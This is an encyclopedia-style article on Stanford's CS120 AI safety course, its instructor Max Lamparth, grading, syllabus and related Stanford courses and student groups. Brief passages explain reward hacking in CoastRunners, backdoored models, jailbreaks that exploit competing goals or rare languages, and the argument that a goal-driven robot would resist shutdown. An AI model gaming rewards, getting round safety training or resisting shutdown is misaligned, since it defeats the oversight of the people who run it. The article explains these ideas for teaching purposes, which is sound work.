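# Stanford's CS120: Introduction to AI Safety, and Related Stanford Courses

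## What CS120 is, who teaches it and when it began

CS120: Introduction to AI Safety is a course in Stanford University's computer science department about how to build AI systems that behave reliably and do not cause harm. Max Lamparth, a physicist by training who now researches language models, created the course and first taught it in spring 2024. The course lasts one quarter, or about ten weeks. Stanford University (2025) introduced the autumn 2025 course with the question "What is safe AI, and how do we make it?" Students mainly read technical research papers, and spend part of the quarter on the social effects of AI and the risks that future systems might bring.

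AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues the wrong goal. Alignment, one part of AI safety, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Not everyone uses "alignment" in quite that sense. A July 2023 Washington Post story, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, explained it as "embedding human ethics into AI systems". The description of Lamparth's course on the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page gives two separate goals for AI systems, which are to follow ethical principles and to "align with the creator's intent". The distinction matters in practice because a system that helps a fraudster is doing what its user intends but is not behaving ethically.

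Students do not need a technical background. In January 2025 Lamparth (2025) wrote on Bluesky that the course was for "people with all backgrounds, including non-technical", and the Initiative describes basic knowledge of machine learning as helpful but not required. The second session of the quarter is an optional recap of machine learning. Lamparth reused a CS120 recording, presumably of this recap, to prepare students for a winter 2025 course on AI governance. Stanford University listed the terms covered in that preparatory lecture, including neural networks, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples) and stochastic gradient descent (adjusting a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors). The readings are mostly technical papers, however, so students who have never read one will probably have to work harder than the word "introduction"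 suggests. The course page links to guides on how to read such papers.

### Max Lamparth and the teaching staff

Lamparth earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in physics at Heidelberg and finished his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in August 2023. He then came to Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow. According to the Hoover Institution, he held that post at Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, Center for International Security and Cooperation, and Center for AI Safety.

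Stanford University's *Max Lamparth* page credits three senior academics with advising his teaching and research. Clark Barrett is a computer scientist and a director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose *Executive Overview* (2026) lists his speciality as formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program or neural network meets its specification. Steve Luby is an epidemiologist and professor of medicine. Paul Edwards directs Stanford's Program in Science, Technology & Society and spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. Barrett is also the professor CS120 students can formally approach with concerns about how the class treats them.

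Lamparth works on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on robustness, which is how reliably a model performs on unusual or hostile inputs. He also studies the decisions language models make when ethics are at stake. His Stanford profile lists two papers from 2024. One is about the inner workings of "backdoored" language models, which carry a hidden fault that a particular input triggers. The other is about the risk of escalation when language models take part in military and diplomatic decisions.

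He has also studied how people test AI. He and his colleagues drew up 46 criteria for judging benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and applied them to 24 common benchmarks. They found large differences in quality. In February 2025 he announced MENTAT, a dataset of ambiguous psychiatric decisions annotated by clinicians. His team used it to study how a patient's demographic details affected the answers of fifteen language models. According to Carnegie Council's *Max Lamparth* page, in 2024 he also had a postdoctoral affiliation with the Brainstorm Lab in Stanford's psychiatry department. Declan Grabb, a physician who wrote with him about MENTAT, gave a guest lecture on AI and mental health in CS120 in October 2025, together with Andrea Vallone of OpenAI.

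On 1 September 2025 Lamparth became a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford, where he belongs to the Technology Policy Accelerator. He joined the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory in the School of Engineering at the same time. He taught the first two runs of the course as a postdoctoral fellow and the autumn 2025 run as a research fellow. He was not a professor in either post, and no other lead instructor appears in any of the three runs, so CS120 depends more on one person's job than a long-standing departmental course would.

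The autumn 2025 schedule lists the two course assistants only as "Liza" and "Naomi". Liza shared a session with Lamparth on formal methods and safe interaction between people and AI, and Naomi shared one on evaluation and AI governance. Both also had sessions in December where students could work on their projects and get feedback. Amelia Hardy also lists CS120 among the courses she has assisted, without giving a year. She probably worked on one of the 2024 runs, since Liza and Naomi filled both assistant posts in 2025. Hardy is now industry partnerships director at the Center for AI Safety, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page.

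### When the course began

The first public sign of the course was the July 2023 Washington Post story, published before Lamparth had his doctorate. In it, Edwards said that a new postdoctoral fellow would lead a class on alignment in the computer science department "next semester". He said that it "will be a regular Stanford class", not one taught by students or outside experts. This set it apart from the AI safety seminar that Stanford students were already running for course credit.

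The Post did not name the fellow, but Lamparth fits the description well. He finished in Munich the following month, came to Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow and had Edwards as an adviser. The class began later than Edwards had suggested. Stanford's profile of Lamparth lists no courses for autumn 2023 or winter 2024. The first course it lists is Introduction to AI Safety in spring 2024, under the numbers CS 120 and STS 10.

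These were two listings of one class. STS stands for Science, Technology & Society, the program Edwards directs, so students could find the course there or in computer science. For the next two academic years, the profile lists the course only as CS 120, and in autumn instead of spring. Stanford University (2024) scheduled the second run from 24 September to 5 December 2024. The third ran from 23 September to 4 December 2025.

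An undated listing from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative seems at first to contradict this order. It gives the course as STS 10, a three-unit class that Lamparth offers in spring, but also includes the AI governance course, which Stanford was still calling new in winter 2025. The most likely explanation is that someone at the Initiative added the governance course without updating the STS 10 entry from spring 2024. That entry describes lectures with readings, weekly quizzes and group discussions. It does not mention the final project that has counted for a third of the grade since autumn 2024, although a short catalogue text could easily have left that out.

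There is firm evidence that CS120 ran in autumn 2025, but it is unclear whether it ran again in autumn 2026. The course website still showed the 2025 schedule in late November 2026, though instructors often leave old pages up. In February 2026, the Stanford Center for AI Safety listed CS120 as a foundational course that Lamparth teaches in autumn. That listing appeared in a document for possible industry partners that was already partly out of date, since it called a September 2025 meeting the Center's "next" one, so the CS120 entry may only describe the autumn 2025 course. Stanford University's *Course Schedule* for winter 2026–27 includes neither CS120 nor any other class by Lamparth, but CS120 would not be expected there because it had moved to autumn two years earlier.

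### How students pass

Stanford University's preliminary *Course Schedule* (2025) lists the class on Tuesdays and Thursdays from 3:00 to 4:20 p.m. in autumn 2025. Attendance is mandatory, though that year students could miss the machine-learning recap, one November lecture that they could watch as a recording, and the December project sessions.

The staff release a weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings, and students have seven days to submit it. Quizzes include material from optional readings only if a lecture has covered it. Later in the quarter the quizzes get shorter to leave time for the final project, and in 2025 the sixth quiz also helped students find a project topic.

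The project is worth a third of the grade. It can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. Lamparth offers this choice so that students from different backgrounds can do something that suits them. Students have to find and cite related work beyond the course papers, for instance by following up the references in a paper from a lecture. Lamparth points them to recent conference and workshop papers for ideas but does not expect work of that standard. In 2025, students who wanted a partner could ask the staff to match them with one. The deadline was 5 p.m. on 5 December, the day after the last session.

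Each student also writes two peer reviews, whose quality counted for a tenth of the grade in 2024 and a twelfth in 2025. The project and the reviews together made up five-twelfths of the 2025 grade, or about 42 per cent. Most of the rest presumably came from the quizzes, the only other written work listed on the course page. If so, keeping up with the weekly reading mattered more to a student's grade than the project did.

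In 2025, an A required 89 per cent, and 55 per cent or below was a fail. Lamparth reserved the A+ for a few outstanding students. Each student had six late days for overdue work during the quarter.

### Auditing and public access

Stanford also lets undergraduates, graduate and professional students, postdoctoral scholars, visiting scholars, faculty and staff audit CS120, which means attending without credit. They must first ask Lamparth, who wants to be sure the room can hold everyone, and then fill in a form. Stanford keeps no official record of auditors, so an audit does not appear on a transcript. People from outside the university cannot audit the course.

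Outsiders can use the course website, which has reading lists, lecture slides and recordings. In his January 2025 post, Lamparth invited anyone who wanted to learn about safe AI to do so. The 2025 collection is fairly complete, with recordings listed for 13 of the 18 sessions before Thanksgiving. Two more are missing because of technical problems, including the opening lecture, for which the website offers the 2024 recording instead. The material from a guest lecture on social-choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is on Ed, the class's online forum. The session on AI and mental health has neither slides nor a recording, and the recording of the last guest lecture was still marked "TBD". Three of the five missing recordings are of guest sessions, and Lamparth had warned that he could not guarantee recordings of visiting speakers.

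At least one person has studied the course this way in public. The LessWrong post *Your AI safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline* is by a blogger who had begun working through Lamparth's lectures and readings alone and was keeping an open journal about them. The first entry responds to the week-one reading, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz. The blogger objects that the paper deals with everyday systems such as self-driving cars and never considers AI with general abilities, and would put existential risk first. People who follow the course from outside get the same papers as enrolled students and most of the lectures, but no feedback from the staff and no credit.

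## What CS120 teaches

CS120 starts with how developers put human preferences into a model and how training data shapes it. Later lectures cover attacks, interpretability and evaluation, then, near the end, how to supervise very capable systems. Stanford says the course focuses on current solutions and their limitations, with examples from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), computer vision and language processing.

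### Model-specific and systemic safety issues

The course overview distinguishes two kinds of safety issue. A model-specific issue is a fault in the behaviour of one AI model, such as a confident wrong answer. A systemic issue is a harm that comes from how people deploy and use AI, even if each model works as designed.

A mental health chatbot, the kind of product Grabb and Vallone's guest lecture covered, illustrates the distinction. The chatbot might agree with a user who says his neighbours are poisoning him, overlook an indirect mention of suicide, or give the wrong dose of a medicine. These are faults in the model, and its developers can test for them and try to train them away. But a chatbot can also cause harm while doing everything its designers intended. Retraining would not fix the problem if a company advertised a general-purpose assistant as a therapist, or if an insurer stopped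 paying for human therapists once the chatbot was available.

Other failures are harder to classify. If a lonely user comes to depend on the chatbot, the model may have learned to flatter people because they gave flattering answers high ratings. But the company chose to train it on those ratings, perhaps because flattered users come back. The harm from the overlooked mention of suicide also depends on the setting. A nurse who reads every conversation in a clinic can catch the error, but someone using the chatbot alone at night has no such protection. The distinction is therefore probably more useful for working out who can fix a problem than for classifying every failure.

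### The first-week reading

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around the software. They argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means, because the word is vague in the same way as "heap". If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, there is no clear point at which it stops being a heap.

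The paper links three philosophical views about what counts as a heap to three ways of building AI. Some philosophers think there is an exact cutoff that nobody knows. Developers who think about safety this way try to learn people's true preferences from more data. Others hold that no description of the world could settle the matter, and the paper connects this view with people's right to refuse a system altogether. A third group says the cutoff depends on what a community agrees to call a heap. The paper associates this view with research on fairness, which has produced many competing definitions and tools for reducing bias. According to the paper, each approach is incomplete without the others.

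The term "hard choices" in the title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better and the two are not equal either, yet the choice may matter a great deal. For the chatbot, one such choice might be whether to alert a user's family when he mentions suicide or keep it confidential. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give the people affected a way to object and to change the design, rather than settle such questions for them.

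They also set out dilemmas that recur during development. One is between verification, which asks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which asks how it behaves in real use. A chatbot could pass every test its developers wrote and still fail with frightened teenagers. (The paper pairs verification with the slogan "was the right system built" and validation with "was the system built right", the reverse of most textbooks.) Another dilemma is between exit, which means users can leave without penalty, and voice, which means they can press for changes. A patient whose clinic offers only the chatbot has little chance of exit, so voice matters more.

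The framework is better at identifying disputes than resolving them. If patients, clinicians and the company still disagree after consultation, the paper gives no rule for who should decide, though it does say that not building the system should remain an option. Consultation also takes time, which is a serious drawback if AI develops quickly. The blogger who studied the course on their own raised a similar concern.

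### Reward functions and human preferences

A reward function gives an AI system a numerical score that it learns to maximise. This causes problems when the score differs from what people want. In a well-known example, an OpenAI system playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. *AI Safety and Security* (Lau, 2025), a lecture at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, includes this example and lists CS120 among some twenty sources.

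Nobody can write down a reward function for a good conversation, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict which answer people would choose. The chatbot then trains against the reward model. In *Starting thoughts on RLHF*, the self-taught blogger admits having assumed that human ratings adjusted the chatbot directly, an approach that would take far too much human time.

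Developers ask for comparisons because people score inconsistently. In an example from another Stanford course's slides, a one-sentence summary of an earthquake report might get 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2 from different judges. People find it easier to say which of two summaries is better.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as:

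P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 per cent. During training, the reward model adjusts its scores so that this formula gives a higher probability to the answers people chose.

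Now suppose that A is blunt advice and B is gentle advice, and that 73 out of 100 users choose A. Every user might prefer blunt advice on most days and gentle advice on others, or 73 users might always want blunt advice and 27 never want it. With one comparison per person, the data and the scores look the same in both cases. But in the second case, a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer would fail the same 27 people every time. The scores also don't measure how much is at stake for each person, so the majority's preference is a poor guide if the 27 are the users in crisis.

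With three answers, scores can fail to represent users' preferences. For example, users might split into three equal groups, which rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

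Combining different people's preferences is a standard problem in social-choice theory, the subject of the October 2025 guest lecture by Martin Castillo-Quintana of the University of Chicago. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. An engineer who averages everyone's ratings has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

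Even for one person, the conditions that would justify a single score mostly fail in practice, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, because preferences change over time and depend on how a question is worded. One response is pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with different values instead of an average person. Slides from another Stanford course give customisation as one reason for it. The blogger instead wonders whether AI companies should share one reward model, perhaps kept by a government laboratory. That would at least make the choice of whose preferences count a public one, but it would also spread any mistake in the scores to every company's products.

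A reward model can also learn the wrong thing when the people comparing answers agree. If they tend to choose longer answers, it may reward length. Lamparth has worked on this problem since the autumn 2025 course. His February 2026 talk at Stanford, *Robust Abstractions of Human Preferences*, covered systematic biases in reward models and ways to reduce them. Three months later, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) reported that a penalty for long answers made a model's answers shorter, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

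He attributes this to developers checking a correction on one set of answers while the model goes on to produce different ones as it trains. He proved that a successful correction, an excessive one and one that replaces one bias with another can all look identical on the developers' tests, even if the testers know the true reward for every answer they test. This makes it harder to rely on removing a reward model's faults one by one, though it does not mean that every such correction fails.

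### Training data, robustness and red teaming

A model can pick up the gaps and prejudices in its training data. If most of the chatbot's examples of depression come from American adults writing in English, it may miss the signs in a teenager who describes the same illness as stomach pain. More data may not help if it has the same gap. An attacker can also tamper with training data, which researchers call data poisoning.

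A model that lacks robustness can fail because of a very small change. In one example from Lau's slides, blank labels stuck on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would hardly notice the labels. Ordinary changes can also cause failures, such as when a self-driving car trained in California first drives in snow.

In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its faults before someone else does. For the chatbot, they might pose as users who hide their distress or who try to persuade it to break its safety rules. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the 2025 guest lecture on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Red teaming can show that a system has faults, but if testers find none, they may only have failed to think of the right attack.

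Lamparth's 2025 lecture on red teaming also covered multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems interact. Lau gives the example of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which developed strategies that surprised their makers. Testing each agent alone would probably not have revealed these strategies.

### Interpretability

Interpretability methods depend on how much of the model a researcher can see. Suppose the chatbot recommends going to the hospital more often for older patients than for younger ones with the same symptoms. A researcher without access to the model's internals can change the age in the description, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes. With full access, she can also look for internal activity that tracks age, suppress it, and check whether the recommendations even out.

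The external test shows that age matters but not how the model uses it. The internal method could show more, but a researcher may trust a neat explanation too much when it covers only part of what the model does. Developers could choose a simpler model that is easier to explain, but Dobbe and colleagues count this among their hard choices because the simpler model may perform worse.

### Validation, formal methods and evaluation

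In both years, Sydney Katz of Stanford lectured on validating AI systems. Validation is hard because serious failures are often rare. If a driving system fails once in ten million miles, a million miles of test driving will probably include no failures, so engineers also need ways to search for the situations most likely to cause one.

Formal methods, which include Barrett's speciality of formal verification, rely on proof instead of samples. An engineer might prove that a classifier will still recognise a certain photograph of a stop sign after any change to its pixels below a set size, including changes that no tester would try. The proof does not cover the blank labels, which change a few pixels by a lot, unless the engineer included them in the specification. The specification also has to be written in mathematical terms, which is manageable for recognising a sign, but nobody knows how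 to do it for giving good advice to a grieving person.

Lau's slides nevertheless present an ambitious proposal under which computer hardware would run only software that had a proof of safety. Lau then asks whether this is wishful thinking, given the commercial and geopolitical interests involved. Writing the specification seems at least as large an obstacle.

Evaluation covers a wider range of tests, including benchmarks. Clinicians cannot read 100,000 chatbot conversations, so a team that wants to check that many may have another language model grade them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints an influential set of instructions for such a judge, which tell it to ignore the order of the two answers it is comparing, their length and the names of the assistants. The model may not comply, but testers can swap the answers and see whether the verdict changes. They still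 need human experts to check a sample, since a verdict that stays the same can still be wrong.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. A programmer can review 50 lines of AI-written code, but not 500,000 lines in a few days. The problem starts well before AI surpasses human experts. The blogger, drawing on one of the course's papers, notes that human raters already struggle to spot errors in summaries.

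One approach is to use AI to help supervise AI. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early version in which people wrote a list of principles but did not label individual answers as harmful. A model criticised and revised its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. They then had a model compare answers and used its judgements for reinforcement learning. This saves people a lot of work, but the supervising model may miss the same mistakes as the model it supervises, so people still need an independent way to find them.

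### Does intelligence want anything?

The lecture "Electric Sheep: What Is Intelligence and Does It Want?" takes its title from Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* It is about whether being intelligent implies having wants. A chess program can beat any person, yet there is no reason to think it minds being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. If he is right, a very capable system would not necessarily be ambitious or kind.

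A system might resist being switched off without wanting anything in the human sense. Lau's slides quote a line familiar in the field: "You can't get the cup of coffee if you're dead." So a robot that plans well and whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Another slide suggests that language models probably have human-like goals because they learn from human writing.

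Both arguments assume that a system pursues the same goal across many situations. A language model might instead have habits that depend on how a request is worded. One test is to block a system's usual route to a result and see whether it tries another.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The course overview is worded the same in both years, but the schedule changed considerably. The 2024 column follows an early version of that year's schedule, in which one guest speaker was still to be announced.

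| Subject | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Two lectures, one on internal methods and one on black-box methods | One lecture |
| Anthropomorphising AI | One lecture | None |
| Attacks on AI | One lecture | One lecture, now including multi-agent systems, and a guest lecture on jailbreaks |
| Formal methods | None | Part of one session |
| Conflicting values | Guest lecture on "multivalue alignment" | Guest lecture on social choice |
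| Mental health | None | Guest lecture |
| AI governance | Guest lecture | Part of one session |
| Last two sessions | Lectures on evaluation and scalable oversight | Project work |

The lecture on anthropomorphising, or treating AI as if it were human, seems the biggest loss. In 2024 it came nine days before "Electric Sheep", so students heard about the dangers of reading human feelings into a machine before they discussed whether one could want things. The topic is also directly relevant to chatbots that people confide in. Grabb and Vallone may have covered some of it.

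Both schedules had six guest sessions, but the speakers' affiliations differed. At least three of the five named guests in 2024 had Stanford ties: Katz; Anka Reuel, who teaches the university's AI governance course with Persily, Reich and colleagues; and Jared Moore, who later taught *How to make a moral agent* (2026) with David Gottlieb. The other two named guests were Sang Truong, on efficient alignment and evaluation, and Robert Moss, on decisions in safety-critical settings.

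Katz was the only guest listed under Stanford on the 2025 schedule. Daniel Johnson came from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and Deb Raji came from the University of California, Berkeley. Other speakers came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so students could hear from people who work on widely used models. Those companies had an interest in how students saw their products, which makes independent guests such as Raji and Johnson a useful balance.

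### Who writes the readings

For the first lecture on preferences, the blogger lists an OpenAI preprint, a conference paper, an overview of RLHF and a Google DeepMind blog post. According to the 2025 course page, Lamparth will also refer to some news articles because AI and its social effects are changing so quickly.

In both years the syllabus warned students that much of the literature on existential risk, especially work on longtermism, "has been authored by white male residents of high income countries". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The staff said they had deliberately chosen work by a broader range of scholars, and asked students to consider how an author's social, economic and political position shapes their views.

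A narrow group of authors can overlook risks they rarely face, though an author's background does not make an argument wrong. *Hard Choices* broadens the reading list mainly by adding philosophy and the social study of technology. It does less to widen the range of countries represented, since its three authors worked at universities in the Netherlands and the United States.

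## Student-led and other Stanford courses on AI safety

Stanford was teaching first-year students about AI as a possible cause of human extinction years before CS120 began. In 2018 Edwards, working with Luby, helped develop a class on preventing extinction. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and a newer threat, advanced AI. According to the July 2023 story in the Anchorage Daily News, Edwards expected students to worry most about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more concerned that AI might become as smart as people and destroy them.

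The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) lists the class as Preventing Human Extinction (COLLEGE 107), a four-unit spring course. Students look at how extinction or near-extinction could happen within 100 years, and at the political, economic and psychological barriers that often defeat attempts to prevent it. The reading includes apocalyptic fiction. The course covers other threats besides AI, so students presumably learn more about why societies ignore warnings than about how a model works.

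Edwards and Luby later launched SERI with more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a charitable organisation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. SERI supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group on AI safety.

### Stanford AI Alignment

That group is presumably Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), which grew out of the university's effective altruism club. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, often by estimating the expected value of different actions. In the 2021–22 academic year the club held more and more events about AI. Gabriel Mukobi, a computer science undergraduate who helped organise the club, noticed that talks on alignment attracted many students the organisers had never met. Some of these students had heard of the club's introductory programme and decided not to apply. Some people also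 felt that the club no longer had room for causes other than AI. In spring 2022 the organisers split off a separate group.

That summer Mukobi published a plan for SAIA. The group would start by reaching as many students as possible through email lists, other student groups and short announcements in lectures. Anyone interested could come to an introductory session with free food and books, then join a reading group. Most would follow an existing curriculum on technical alignment, while public policy students could take one on governance. Mukobi expected many people to leave at this stage and did not mind, since they would have learned that they did not want to work in the field.

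Students who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organisers would become "Core Members". SAIA would give them regular one-to-one meetings, weekly coworking sessions and help finding a job. Former members would return as mentors. Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could run two reading groups of eight people, meet five Core Members and put on one event. Four organisers could therefore support 64 readers and 20 Core Members.

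The plan is based on the belief that AI safety is short of talented people and that many suitable students have never heard of it. One objection is that the field needs a few exceptional researchers more than it needs many good ones. Mukobi replied that a wider search would also find more exceptional researchers, and that governance, security and operations needed staff too.

He took more seriously the objection that SAIA might train people who would go on to make AI more powerful. He argued that even if half of them did, the other half would matter more, because far fewer people worked on safety than on capabilities. This argument is less convincing when the same work advances both. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots easier to steer and also much better products.

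Mukobi used "alignment" more broadly than most researchers do, to include governance, strategy and any other work that directly reduces existential risk from AI. He avoided the term "AI safety" because Stanford already had a Center for AI Safety, and he wanted to make clear that the new group focused on long-term and catastrophic risks. He still hoped to attach SAIA to SERI, or even to the Center, to benefit from their reputations.

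In June 2023, after SAIA's first academic year, Mukobi added a note to the plan. He thought the year had been "quite successful", but said SAIA had "diverged significantly" from parts of the plan, without explaining how.

### The seminar for credit

The plan never mentions course credit, which is one likely difference. In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists about a student-led seminar on AI safety that counted towards a degree. He offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. He wrote that AI with human values could help end disease and poverty, and that failure could mean human extinction. He did not mention effective altruism in the email.

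The newspaper story does not give the seminar's course number, faculty sponsor or reading list. The readings probably came from AI Safety Fundamentals, the curriculum that Mukobi had planned to use in the reading groups. An OpenAI employee developed it, and student groups at other universities had already used it.

By spring 2023 SAIA had begun a second round of discussions, at introductory and intermediate levels. The Anchorage Daily News reported that 100 students had completed them by July. This is a large number for a group in its first year, but it may include people who took part without credit. It also doesn't show how many students went into alignment careers because of SAIA, which was the main measure of success in Mukobi's plan.

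It is unclear whether the seminar ran for credit again after that year. Neither SERI nor the Stanford Center for AI Safety lists it among its courses, but both focus on classes taught by faculty and researchers, so they would probably omit a student-led one anyway.

Mukobi led the group into his master's degree. By 2024 he was a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and about to start a doctorate at Berkeley. He had also co-written, with Reuel and Lamparth, the study of military escalation by language models listed on Lamparth's Stanford profile. The student group and the faculty courses therefore had people in common.

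In 2026 Stanford AI Alignment still had a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. It listed the group's mission as moving students into "highly-impactful careers in AI safety", building a community at Stanford and doing research. The profile showed no upcoming events, though the group may well advertise its meetings elsewhere. The profile's wording suggests that members no longer worry much about sounding like the Center.

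### Criticism of student groups

By mid-2023, about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe had AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy funded much of this activity. Its university fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. It is unclear from the newspaper story whether anyone at SAIA received the fellowship.

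Critics objected that this money gave one set of fears too much influence. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists wanted more attention for harms people already suffer, such as biased mortgage decisions. Others, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, complained that talk of catastrophe would slow useful technology.

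Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the more speculative risks had needed funding because few other people took them seriously. He compared them with pandemics, which also seemed theoretical until the coronavirus arrived. He agreed that algorithmic racism deserves a strong response but said it has the same root cause as the speculative risks, which is that AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended.

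The comparison with pandemics is a fair defence of funding neglected work. The claim about a shared cause is weaker. A mortgage model might reject more Black applicants because it accurately copies past lending decisions, as its programmers intended. Aligning it better with the programmers' intentions would not help those applicants. Levine's reply also doesn't address how a student debate is affected when one donor can pay its organisers more than many graduates earn.

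Edwards had a different complaint, about how this community checks its ideas. People post their work on online forums and revise it after reading the comments, which he saw as a kind of peer review. He liked how readable the results were, but said that "the academic world is being cut out". Mukobi's plan partly supports this. To protect SAIA's reputation, he intended to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who did not think alignment was worth working on. They were the people most likely to find mistakes in the group's arguments.

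But Mukobi meant this to last only until the group was better established, and he wanted members to publish at mainstream machine-learning conferences. He later published several papers at workshops of those conferences himself. When a reporter told him that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

SAIA distanced itself from Nick Bostrom, one of the movement's best-known figures, after an old message in which he made racist claims about intelligence came to light in January 2023. The group stopped giving away copies of his book *Superintelligence*. Mukobi regarded the message as Bostrom's failure, not the movement's.

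### What the other courses mean by safety

The faculty and research staff who teach the other courses start from quite different ideas of what could go wrong.

| Course | Instructors | Term | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI Governance (STS 14/CS 134) | Reuel and Lamparth, with Koyejo and Edwards | Winter 2025 | Who should control AI, and can the rules work in practice? |
| Aligning Superintelligence (MS&E 338) | Not named on the course website | Not given | Will a system much smarter than people do what its operator intends? |
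| Validation of Safety-Critical Systems (AA228V/CS238V) | Katz | Winter | Does the system meet its safety requirements? |
| Governing Artificial Intelligence (CS 283) | Persily, Reich, Reuel and Koyejo | Autumn 2025 | How should law and institutions respond to AI? |
| How to Make a Moral Agent (CS 186/PHIL 86) | Moore and Gottlieb | Spring 2026 | Can an AI system be morally responsible? |

#### Governance

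Introduction to AI Governance is the course most similar to CS120. Lamparth helped teach it, it has no technical prerequisites, and students read mainly research papers. Stanford's course page divides governance into organisational, national and international levels. For the mental health chatbot, an organisational measure might be the company's own testing before release. A national one might be a law on what the company can advertise, and an international one might be an agreement between countries to recognise each other's safety checks.

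The course covers technical material where a rule depends on it. In the session on jailbreaks, Lamparth covered two reasons why safety training fails. First, a model's goals can compete, so an attacker words a request so that refusing it looks unhelpful. Second, safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle. A model might refuse a dangerous question in English but answer it in a rare language or a simple code. A regulator who doesn't know this might accept a test that uses only English. The class then discussed audits and disclosure rules that might catch both kinds of failure.

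Reuel taught the session on national rules, which compared the European Union, the United States and China. A "horizontal" law, such as the EU's AI Act, covers many uses of AI, while "vertical" rules, such as China's measures on generative AI, cover one kind. The session also covered the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the risk that companies with the necessary expertise end up writing their own rules. Reuel was a vice chair of the group drafting that code, so she knew the process well but was also judging her own work.

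The class asked whether institutions for aviation or nuclear energy could serve as models for regulating AI internationally. Under one proposal, jurisdictional certification, an international body would check whether countries regulate AI properly, and other countries could restrict trade with those that fail. Another proposal was a joint research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

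On 31 January 2025 the class discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released its R1 model 11 days earlier. This is the only session without a summary on the course page, so the instructors probably added it at short notice. In the last week, students looked at arguments on both sides of the debate about existential risk.

Students could write either eight two-page papers or one long paper for their grade, and those who did both kept the higher mark. It is unclear whether the course has run since winter 2025. SERI still lists it as a winter class taught by Lamparth, but he has no classes on the winter 2026–27 schedule.

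#### Aligning superintelligence

MS&E 338, in Stanford's management science and engineering department, spends a whole quarter on the risk that Introduction to AI Governance left until its last week. The course website, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an AI much smarter than humans in practically all areas of activity, and calls it plausible that people will build one within a couple of decades. The website gives no year, but the course probably ran after May 2023, because the site mentions people calling AI risk a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, which closely matches a public statement from that month.

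The instructors leave out misuse, bias, misinformation, the governance of a world with superintelligence, the moral status of the machines, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. If a criminal uses an AI system to commit fraud, they treat this as misalignment between humans, which is outside the scope of the course. The remaining problem, with one operator and one machine, is clear enough to put into equations, but it excludes much of what Dobbe and colleagues call safety in CS120's first reading.

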